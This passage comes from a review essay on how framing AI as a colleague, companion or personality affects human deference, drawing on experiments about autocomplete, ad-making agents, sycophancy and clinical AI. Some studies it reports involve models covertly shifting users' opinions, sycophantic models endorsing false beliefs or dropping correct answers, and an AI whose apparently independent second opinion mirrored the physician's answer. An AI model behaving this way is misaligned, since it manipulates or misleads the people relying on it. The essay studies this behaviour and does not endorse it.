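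Wiles has been more careful when presenting the work to other researchers. The abstract for her April talk, MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), limits the 16% figure to companies that have put AI on the org chart. According to HCAMag, a newer version of the paper, published in July as *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, also gives 16% for the same managers.

Some accounts also mix up the survey and the experiment. Rogelberg writes that people in the AI-employee group were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the March draft, the experiment had no detectable effect on worry about job security, which about 21% of the AI-tool group had. The survey did find that managers worried more and trusted less when their leaders described AI as a teammate or employee. But that is only a correlation, and leaders who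 talk about AI employees may also be the ones planning to cut jobs.

### Machines, tools and companions

Wiles and colleagues told managers about a particular AI and its job. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, instead changed how people thought about language models in general. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data, but differed in one section. The machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video described the tasks a model is good for, and the companion video presented the model as a potential social partner with intentions of its own.

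Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

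People who had watched the companion video believed more in the AI's mind but trusted the output of language models less than those who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). This makes sense if people value tools for being dependable and companions for other reasons. A company that presents its design agent as a friendly partner may make the agent seem more human but its work seem less reliable.

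The second study tested whether the videos also changed behaviour. In August 2025, 604 new participants watched the same videos or none, then answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. One asked whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a response of about 100 words from Theta, a fictitious AI system. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Separately, half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that diving is possible and then that it is banned there.

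Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no detectable difference. The rate was 76.6% after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% with no video. Chen and colleagues did not record what participants would have answered on their own, so these rates include some answers that participants would have given without Theta. But they had chosen questions that few people could answer unaided, which suggests that participants often deferred to Theta.

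The machine video made people more cautious about contradictory answers. Participants overall followed these less often than consistent ones (62% against 85%), and the gap was wider among those who had watched the machine video (57% against 87%). If the video had no effect on the gap, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

This is greater vigilance but not, strictly speaking, appropriate reliance. Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so doubting them could not by itself make participants more accurate. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is usually a better warning sign. If a design agent recommends three screens "to keep the form short" and then lists five, a designer who notices has good reason to check the recommendation. The companion video didn't make people follow contradictory answers noticeably more often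 than the other videos or no video did. The result therefore also suggests that reminding people how a language model works may encourage checking more than avoiding the word "companion" would.

Chen and colleagues' companion was more like a friend than a co-worker, and nothing was at stake in the scuba diving quiz. Designers also spend far longer with an agent than these participants spent with Theta, and even that brief contact had some effect. In the companion group, people who took the quiz before rating the AI's mind gave it lower cognitive ratings than those who rated it first (5.41 against 5.83). The tool group showed a similar drop. Using a system that contradicted itself had begun to undo what the video had taught them. If the same happens at work, designers will come to judge an agent more by its record than by how it was introduced.

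### When the label concerns the person

A label can have a much larger effect when it describes a human colleague. In experiments by Samuel Meyers and others, supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the quality of the work. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI* that they trusted the employee 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI, and 24% of the time when the employee had. The supervisors were judging a person who had used AI, not an AI with a job title, so the result doesn't contradict the small effects that Wiles and Chen found. But a designer who presents an agent's screens to a manager is in much the same position as those employees. The manager may distrust the designer for using the agent, even if the designer regards it as a trusted colleague.

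## Does an AI with opinions or a personality change people's judgements more?

ALEX-3, the AI employee whose documents managers reviewed, never recommended anything or defended its work, but a design agent does both. Its opinions might persuade a designer, or they might give the designer something to argue with and so lead to a more careful decision. Most experiments on this concern writing, advertisements and puzzles rather than screen designs.

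### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test that asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used an editor that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept each suggestion word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early language model, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good when helping one group and that it is bad when helping the other.

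Another 500 people then judged what opinion each sentence expressed. Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, participants still typed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and accepted only 11.5% whole. Haste explains some of the shift. On a scale from −1 to 1, the shift was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

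In a later survey of participants' own views, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half its effect on the writing. Similarly, a designer may ship a layout that an agent favours without coming to prefer it.

Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. When it shared their view, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. When it contradicted their view, 30% disagreed, but more than half still found the suggestions balanced. Only about 20% of the participants it contradicted thought that it had inspired or changed their argument.

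### What the follow-up studies add

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, published two further experiments in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who saw suggestions favouring the tests ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

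Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who got its suggestions while writing, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before they wrote. Those who had a slanted assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while those without one did not.

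Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling participants about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift. A designer who has read that an agent favours certain looks may therefore still drift toward those looks.

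*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how this influence arises by having 19 people write with a slanted assistant, then interviewing each person over a replay of their session. Suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they wanted to say, so they stopped thinking up ideas and started judging the AI's. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. They often kept a suggestion as long as they didn't disagree with it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

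These writers felt in control throughout, because they could always delete what they had accepted. Some also took the AI's polished sentences as a sign that it knew the subject. Ibrahim and colleagues warn against mistaking style for reliability in this way. The mistake seems at least as likely in design, where polish is part of what the agent is supposed to deliver.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 people from the 2023 experiment. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even when the analysis accounted for text they accepted directly. But the model continued text that people had already started, so some suggestions may have followed the writer's choice of topic instead of causing it. The interviews are better evidence for the explanation, but they covered only 19 people, too few to show how common it is.

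A designer who asks an agent for a sign-up flow and receives three finished screens is in a similar position to these writers. The designer starts by looking for faults in the screens and may never work out what they would have drawn themselves. But a design agent usually waits for a request, while the writing assistants interrupted people mid-thought. A designer who plans before asking has more to compare the screens with.

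None of these assistants argued for its suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues presented theirs as a support tool with no persona, and participants' comments showed little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. An AI can therefore change people's work and views without seeming like a colleague. The comparison with the list of arguments also suggests that a design agent's drafts may influence users more than the reasons it gives for them, but no one has tested this.

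### Making advertisements with an agent that has a personality

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the experiment closest to design work. In it, 1,258 Americans each worked with an AI agent to make display ads for a real think tank's annual report. The agent ran on GPT-4o and shared a live workspace with the person. Every ten seconds it could send a message, rewrite the text, choose an image, generate a new one, or wait. Only the person could submit an ad. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could, and the best work could win a $100 bonus.

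Ju and Aral used a short questionnaire to measure participants' Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and randomly instructed each agent to be high or low on each trait. The pairs produced 7,266 ads. Another 1,168 people rated the ads' text and images and how likely they would be to click on each ad.

On average, extraverted agents led to better text and conscientious agents to worse text. The effect of an agent's personality also depended on the person working with it. The table shows which pairings had detectable effects and which ratings they changed.

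| Person high in | Worse ratings with an agent high in | Better ratings with an agent high in |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness (text, images, clicks) | Extraversion (text) |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness (text) | Conscientiousness or openness (text and images) |
| Openness | Agreeableness (text) | Conscientiousness (text) |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion (text), openness (images) | None detected |
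| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness (clicks) | None detected |

The three largest effects on overall quality were all harmful: 0.39 standard deviations for extraverted people with conscientious agents, 0.29 for conscientious people with agreeable agents, and 0.26 for neurotic people with conscientious agents. These figures compare people at opposite extremes of a trait. The first, for example, is how much the effect of a conscientious agent differs between people with the lowest and highest possible extraversion scores on the questionnaire, so the difference between two typical users would be smaller.

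In the 1995 Stanford personality study, people preferred a computer whose manner matched their own. In Ju and Aral's study, matching helped extraverted and conscientious people make better ads, but it didn't help everyone. Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference predicts which pairs work well. They had not predicted most of the pairing effects they found, and their results come from one version of one model.

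The personality instructions also changed the agents' language only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on measures such as how often they asked permission or sounded enthusiastic. A design agent with a more obvious personality might have larger or different effects.

Ju and Aral used a language model to label the conversations behind the three most harmful pairings. In each pairing, the agents questioned or challenged their partners slightly less, and took direction slightly more, than agents with the opposite setting. Ju and Aral suggest that this compliance may have made the ads worse. That would support giving agents opinions, but the experiment didn't randomly assign how much the agents pushed back. If a lack of pushback generally made ads worse, agreeable agents should also have lowered quality on average, but Ju and Aral report no such effect.

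The paper's main results cover the finished ads and people's ratings of the teamwork. They show that an agent's personality can affect the quality of joint work, although no pairing had a detectable effect on the ratings. They don't show whether people deferred more to agents with some personalities than others, for example by editing or overruling them less.

Ju and Aral also ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X. Ads rated one standard deviation higher for text drew 7.0% more clicks per view, and those rated one standard deviation higher for images cost 3.9% less per click. From this they estimate that the largest pairing effect corresponds to a difference of about 2.7% in clicks. This is only a rough guide, because they multiplied the pairing's effect on overall quality by the click figure for text quality alone. Ju and Aral also co-founded a company that offers AI personalisation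 services.

### How people divided the work with an agent

The same sessions in October 2024 also included 976 people who worked with another person. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) compares the two kinds of team. People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people with a human partner, and the AI did 58% of the text work. In human pairs, a partner's average share is necessarily 50%.

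This could be deference, but people with an AI partner also sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of them concerned the task. Someone who tells an agent to shorten a headline uses as much judgement as someone who deletes the words by hand. The agent also inserted whole passages at once, which left people less to type. Ju and Aral counted changes to the text and the characters each partner contributed, but neither measures how carefully people read the agent's work before submitting it.

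The ratings suggest that letting the AI write the text was mostly sensible. On a seven-point scale, ads made with AI scored 0.32 points higher for text than ads made by two people, but 0.14 points lower for images. Among people with an AI partner, those who delegated more of the writing had better-rated text, though their ads were also more alike. The lower image ratings could mean that people accepted poor choices from the agent, or that two people choose images better together than one person does with GPT-4o. The study had no comparison group of people working alone.

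People also seemed to adjust how much they relied on the agent as they worked. Within a few minutes of people praising the agent's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points. Praise between human partners had no detectable effect of this kind. People who spent more of their messages on building rapport or expressing feelings made lower-rated ads when working with an AI, while in human pairs such messages were associated with higher output. These are correlations, and people struggling with the task may have chatted more.

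Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI until after the task. Even so, 94.5% of those with an AI partner correctly identified it as an AI, while 57.4% of those with a human partner correctly identified them as human. Anyone who chose the midpoint of the scale was counted as believing their partner was an AI, which somewhat inflates the first figure and lowers the second. Still, most people apparently recognised the AI from its behaviour, so their editing may reflect what they already believed about AI as well as how this agent behaved. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of opinions, because the agents differed from the human partners in many other ways, including speed.

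### Confident and hedged wording

The Stanford study of dominant and submissive computers recorded what people thought of a confident computer but not whether they followed it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) come closer to measuring this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A human helper can see a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI can see the 24 pieces, several of which look alike, but not the target. The helper can't see what the AI has placed and has to rely on the AI's message.

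The 210 participants in their human study read recorded exchanges and said how they would respond to the AI's latest move. When they saw only its original message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The messages were often vague, sometimes just repeating the helper's own words. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and an expression of doubt on wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones.

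That is a large improvement, but the researchers placed the hedges on moves they knew were wrong. A working agent has to rely on its own estimate of its uncertainty. When the researchers placed hedges where the model was uncertain, the hedges could do more harm than good. Given one wrong move and one right move picked at random, the model was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. People who deferred to these hedges did not make better decisions.

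For a design agent, "I'm not sure about this font" is therefore useful only if the agent is more often wrong about the fonts it doubts. If it hedged every recommendation, people might accept fewer of the good ones as well as the bad ones. Models also seldom express doubt without being asked. In the recorded games, the probabilities the model gave to its own actions implied 97% confidence on average, but it was right 53% of the time. The models asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

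The participants were judging recordings, so a wrong decision had no consequences for them and they couldn't ask questions. In live work, people also learn from results. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did.

### Warmth and the first person

A friendly agent may seem more like a colleague without seeming much more trustworthy. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, mostly students, talk to a chatbot about topics ranging from biology to relationship advice. The researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to minimal, medium or maximal, and participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

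| Change from minimal to maximal | Seemed human | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence | No detectable effect | +2.31 | +3.02 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence affected trust far more than warmth did. Raising warmth from medium to maximal did not detectably increase trust. The sizes of these effects depend on how extreme each setting was, and a chatbot told to be minimally competent may have been useless, whereas a cold one could still answer the question. Kadambi and colleagues measured trust rather than acceptance of the chatbot's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether warmth makes people believe more of a chatbot's wrong answers.

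Warmth can still lead to more errors by making the AI less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the error rates of five models by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. If warmth raises an AI's wrong answers from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, a person who accepts 80% of wrong answers will accept 24 instead of 8, without being any less careful.

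Speaking in the first person is another humanlike habit. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that words such as "I" were far more common in GPT-4o's replies than any other sign of personhood. There is little evidence on whether "I would cut this screen" makes people accept more bad advice than "this screen could go". The puzzle experiment didn't test this, because it had no version in which the AI reported its moves impersonally.

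### When the agent disagrees

An agent that disagrees might make people think harder, because they have to answer its objections. Or it might just persuade them, especially if it argues better than they do. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran two experiments relevant to both possibilities. They used four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed in manner. The "objective" version judged claims on their merits and kept its view unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The mildly sycophantic version offered support before gentle criticism, and the strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default version had no instructions about manner.

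In the first experiment, 200 people talked with one of these versions about three proposals: stricter moderation of social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 other people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions, and revised their drafts. The first row of the table comes from a separate test without participants, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers.

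| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that changed the person's opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions that made the opinion more extreme | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions that lowered the person's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
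| Average words added to an email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Average gain in email score (0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The objective version changed people's minds no more often than the others, but it moved them 0.36 points further toward opposing the proposals than the default version did. It may have persuaded them, since an AI told to find problems in people's reasoning will tend to raise objections. But if most participants began in favour of the proposals, thinking harder could have moved them the same way. Naveed and Fain point out that people who moved toward opposition were not necessarily closer to the right answer.

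The fall in confidence is the best sign that disagreement made people reflect. But it is based on few cases, roughly 20 discussions with the objective version and 5 with the default if the groups were about equal in size. The difference between these two versions is statistically clear, but the overall test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes. Lower confidence is also an improvement only for people who were too confident.

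The emails are also inconclusive. People added more words after feedback from the objective version than from the mildly sycophantic one. They may have been putting in more effort, or they may have been deferring to a more critical AI by doing what it told them to do. A language model rated the final emails about equally good in every group, but the task may have been too easy for better feedback to make a difference.

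To tell whether disagreement makes designers think or mainly persuades them, researchers would have to have the agent raise some bad objections as well as good ones. Designers should accept more of the good objections and reject more of the bad if disagreement makes them think, but accept more of both if it mainly persuades them. None of the experiments described here did this with an agent that argued back.

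Users trusted the more candid, objective version less than the default (3.73 against 4.26 on a five-point scale) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 against 4.41). They also found it less respectful than any of the other versions, although it had been instructed to be respectful. Microsoft employees had rated candour as more important in an AI co-worker than in a human one, so people may like the idea of a frank agent more than the experience of using one. But the instructions changed the AI's tone as well as how much it agreed, and a tactful agent with the same opinions might have scored better. Users did not rate the version designed to be more sycophantic detectably higher than the default.

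The default version already agreed with users a good deal. When users said they really liked a piece of work, it gave more positive feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 65.2% for the objective version. A figure of 50% would mean no effect. The works were poems, arguments and mathematics, but a designer who tells an agent they like a layout can probably expect a similar response.

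The flattery experiments of the 1990s found that praise improves people's opinion of their own performance, and sycophancy from a language model can have further effects. Naveed and Fain cite research in which sycophantic AI made people surer they were right in personal conflicts and less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment they cite, it made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

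The usual measures of deference miss this kind of harm. Suppose the designer who planned six sign-up screens asks a sycophantic agent for its view, and it replies that six is exactly right. The designer ships six screens, now more confident in them, but an experiment would record no deference. The weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice matches the first answer, because the formula would divide by zero, and the switch fraction only includes cases where the two disagree.

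## Is it the colleague relationship, or competence, effort and responsibility?

People also defer to AI tools that do not act like colleagues. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. It suggested a category on the standard breast imaging scale, without conversation or supporting arguments. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. By comparison, an AI's job title had little or no effect on how well most managers found errors.

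A designer who accepts an agent's three sign-up screens may likewise have reasons that have nothing to do with seeing it as a colleague.

### Rival explanations

| Cause | Why the designer accepts the screens | When acceptance should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | The agent has usually been right | After earlier screens did well in tests |
| Lack of skill | The designer can't tell good screens from bad | When the user is a novice |
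| Saved effort | Checking costs more than it seems worth | When time is short or faults are hard to verify |
| Automation bias | The agent's output replaces the designer's own search | When the agent answers first or the work looks finished |
| Responsibility passed on | Someone else will answer for mistakes | When another person or team shares the blame |
| Colleague relationship | The designer treats the agent as a teammate | When the agent seems like a fellow worker, all else being equal |

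Ibrahim and colleagues trace reliance to users' judgements of how likely the AI is to be right, how likely they are to be right without it, and how much is at stake. A colleague relationship could work through any of these, for instance by making the agent seem more expert. The relationship is a separate cause only if people accept more from an AI colleague than from a tool they consider equally competent when the stakes are the same.

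In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) doubt that the colleague relationship itself leads people to defer. They call humanlike qualities "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference. Such qualities make an AI seem like something that could take over a judgement, but most of us know plenty of people we wouldn't ask to interpret a contract or choose a restaurant. To defer, we must also believe that the other party knows better. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the finding that a chatbot's competence affected trust far more than its warmth did.

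### Track record and skill

Dratsch and colleagues had no group that saw mistakes from the start, so their experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions mattered. In *Who's Sense is This?*, Cheng and Houben (2026) conclude from earlier research on AI-assisted design that satisfying early results give people a good impression of an AI, which leads them to over-rely on it. The recipe-app programmer's first screen made a good impression on him in this way.

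Skill greatly affects how people respond to a wrong answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of nearly 800 people who used an AI to judge skin conditions. The AI's written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students, who had clinical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

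Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. The same may be true in design. A designer who hears that "people abandon long forms" can recall long forms that people did complete, but a programmer with no design experience may have only the agent's statement to judge by.

The mammogram results show that expertise doesn't always protect people from AI errors, and training in AI doesn't always protect them either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

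Experience with an AI also changes how close people feel to it, which makes the causes of deference harder to separate. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a language model on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the model seemed. A designer who has used an agent for months may therefore feel closer to it and think it more competent.

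### Saved effort and finished-looking work

People defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify independently, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Design agents produce a lot of output that is tedious to verify. Checking one screen for spelling takes seconds, but finding a dead end in a sign-up flow means trying every route through it.

Work that looks finished may also discourage checking. NYU Langone Health in New York tried using an AI tool to draft summaries of hospital stays for 100 admissions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of summaries written by physicians, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts.

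Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) has similar data for a wider range of work. It covers 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026, of which 1,209 produced an artifact such as an app, a document or code. In those conversations, users were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or ask the model to explain its reasoning (3.1).

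These users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and refine the result over several exchanges (9.7), so they were not simply making less effort. Across the whole sample, conversations with this refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning. Artifact conversations had more refinement but less questioning, so the drop in questioning is unlikely to come from users accepting the first version and leaving.

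Anthropic suggests that people may think polished output needs no further questions, but it also offers less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in an interface than in a legal analysis, and users may test an app outside the chat, where the researchers couldn't observe them. The study also relied on a language model to classify the conversations. People weren't randomly assigned to make artifacts, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

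A finished example can also narrow a designer's thinking before there is anything to approve. Design researchers call this fixation. People reproduce features of an example they have seen, even when they are trying not to. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which designers who saw AI-generated images showed more fixation than a comparison group and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. According to *FocusGen* (2026), fixation affects experts as well as novices. A picture in a magazine can have the same effect, so fixation doesn't require any belief about who made the example. If fixation explains why designers keep an agent's layout, they should keep it about as often when no name is attached.

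### Shared responsibility

The study of managers couldn't show whether feeling less responsible makes people careless. Liu and Wu (2026) varied responsibility directly in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 96 physicians to four groups of 24. In each group, a statement and later prompts divided responsibility differently between the physician and the AI's developers. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer.

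| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| "Dynamic", with a reminder when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Physicians told that they shared responsibility equally did worse than those told that they were fully responsible (p = 0.047), though their difference from physicians told nothing about responsibility could be chance (p = 0.07). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not help, perhaps because they already assumed it.

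The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, but one was the least accurate of the four and the other the most accurate. The groups had started out about equally accurate, so the difference must come mostly from which advice they accepted.

The groups were small, and Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The reminder in the dynamic group may have worked by making physicians stop and think, regardless of its message about blame. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about telling designers that they and the AI team are "jointly responsible" for a sign-up flow.

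### Why people also reject good advice

People generally give their own first answer more weight than someone else's, even when the other person is equally well informed. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own view but not for the other person's. An agent that explains itself supplies some of those missing reasons, so people could discount its suggestions less and accept them more often, whether or not they see it as a colleague.

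People can do worse by discounting an AI's advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. Among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good advice, but others may never have received it because they didn't know how to ask.

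A follow-up suggests that part of the problem was how physicians worked with the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately, then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed. Scores averaged 75% without the AI, 82% when it gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not detectably higher than the scores of physicians who used it. The trial changed what the AI did and, despite the title, did not test the effect of calling it a teammate.

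People can also become less willing to rely on an AI after seeing it make a mistake. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. Cheng and Houben compare this with later research in which people preferred algorithms to human judgement, and infer that aversion is more common when mistakes have serious consequences. If so, designers would be more willing to follow an agent's advice about a button colour than about an identity check. But the two lines of research also differed in other ways, including whether people had watched the algorithm fail.

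Experiments may also exaggerate how readily people adopt an AI's judgement at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart. This counts against widespread copying, although some doctors may have adopted the chatbot's view in individual cases.

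### Designers who work to a machine's score

In *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese company that makes online advertisements. The company requires them to use a program, called AdScoreAI in the study, that predicts how well an advertisement will perform and gives it a single score. A new design must score higher than the project's best current advertisement. Designers submit about nine designs a day, and normally no other designer reviews them first.

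AdScoreAI gives no reasons, has no personality and never argues, yet the designers relied on it heavily. They gave several of the reasons in the table above. Some trusted a system trained on a lot of data more than their own taste. One said letting the AI choose was easier when there were many projects and little time. That designer also felt backed up by the thought that "AI chose it, so it must be good", and found the score convenient when the sales team asked for the reasons behind a design. Another used to ask colleagues which material was better but no longer needed to. Company rules also led designers to keep adjusting work they already considered good enough until it beat the benchmark.

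Designers' trust rose and fell with results. One designer at first tried to beat the benchmark by as much as possible, but settled for just passing it after noticing that high scores didn't reliably lead to good performance. One of the most experienced designers lost all trust after an image of the Earth exploding scored well in a campaign aimed at women. This designer still had to meet the benchmark, but that is more like following a rule than deferring to a judgement.

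One designer called the AI a "partner in decluttering", and another described a partnership. The program did nothing to encourage this beyond helping them choose. Their sense of partnership may have come from relying on the AI, rather than leading them to rely on it.

The study did not measure whether following the score improved the advertisements. Most of its authors work for the parent company that developed the program, and a manager at the design company selected the interviewees.

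### When following the agent is the right choice

Lack and colleagues discuss a philosophical account of when to defer, in which you may treat someone as an authority on a question if you have good reason to think they will answer it more accurately than you would. In a stricter version, the pre-emption thesis, an authority's view should replace your own weighing of the evidence instead of being added to it. On this account, a programmer with poor taste is right to follow an agent with good taste, and would make the screens worse by insisting on a compromise.

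Some medical evidence also supports this. In Columbia's study, people deferred more to the AI's recommendation if they saw it first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who saw it second. Deferring more plausibly helps when the AI is that accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an argument in the medical journal *JAMA* that physician supervision may sometimes lower accuracy, partly because physicians misjudge when to trust a model.

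But an agent's overall record can hide the decisions the user knows more about. Suppose a non-designer and an agent disagree about 100 choices in a banking app. Eighty are ordinary layout questions, on which the agent is right 64 times and the user would be right 44 times. (Both can be right when two options are equally good.) The other 20 depend on something the agent doesn't know, such as a legal duty to check identity or the fact that many customers are over 70. The agent is right on 8 of these and the user on 18.

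Always following the agent gives 72 good choices, never following it gives 62, and following it on layout but overruling it on the other 20 choices gives 64 + 18 = 82. The user can do this without any taste in design, as long as they can recognise which choices depend on the company's goals, customers or constraints. Lack and colleagues warn that people instead infer broader competence from a narrow success. A user might, for example, wrongly take good typography as evidence that an agent knows banking law.

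An agent's agreement can also mislead. When the AI in Everett and colleagues' study gave a second opinion, it had already seen the physician's answer. Its agreement was weak evidence that the physician was right, because in a sample of these cases its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

### Scoring over-reliance where taste is involved

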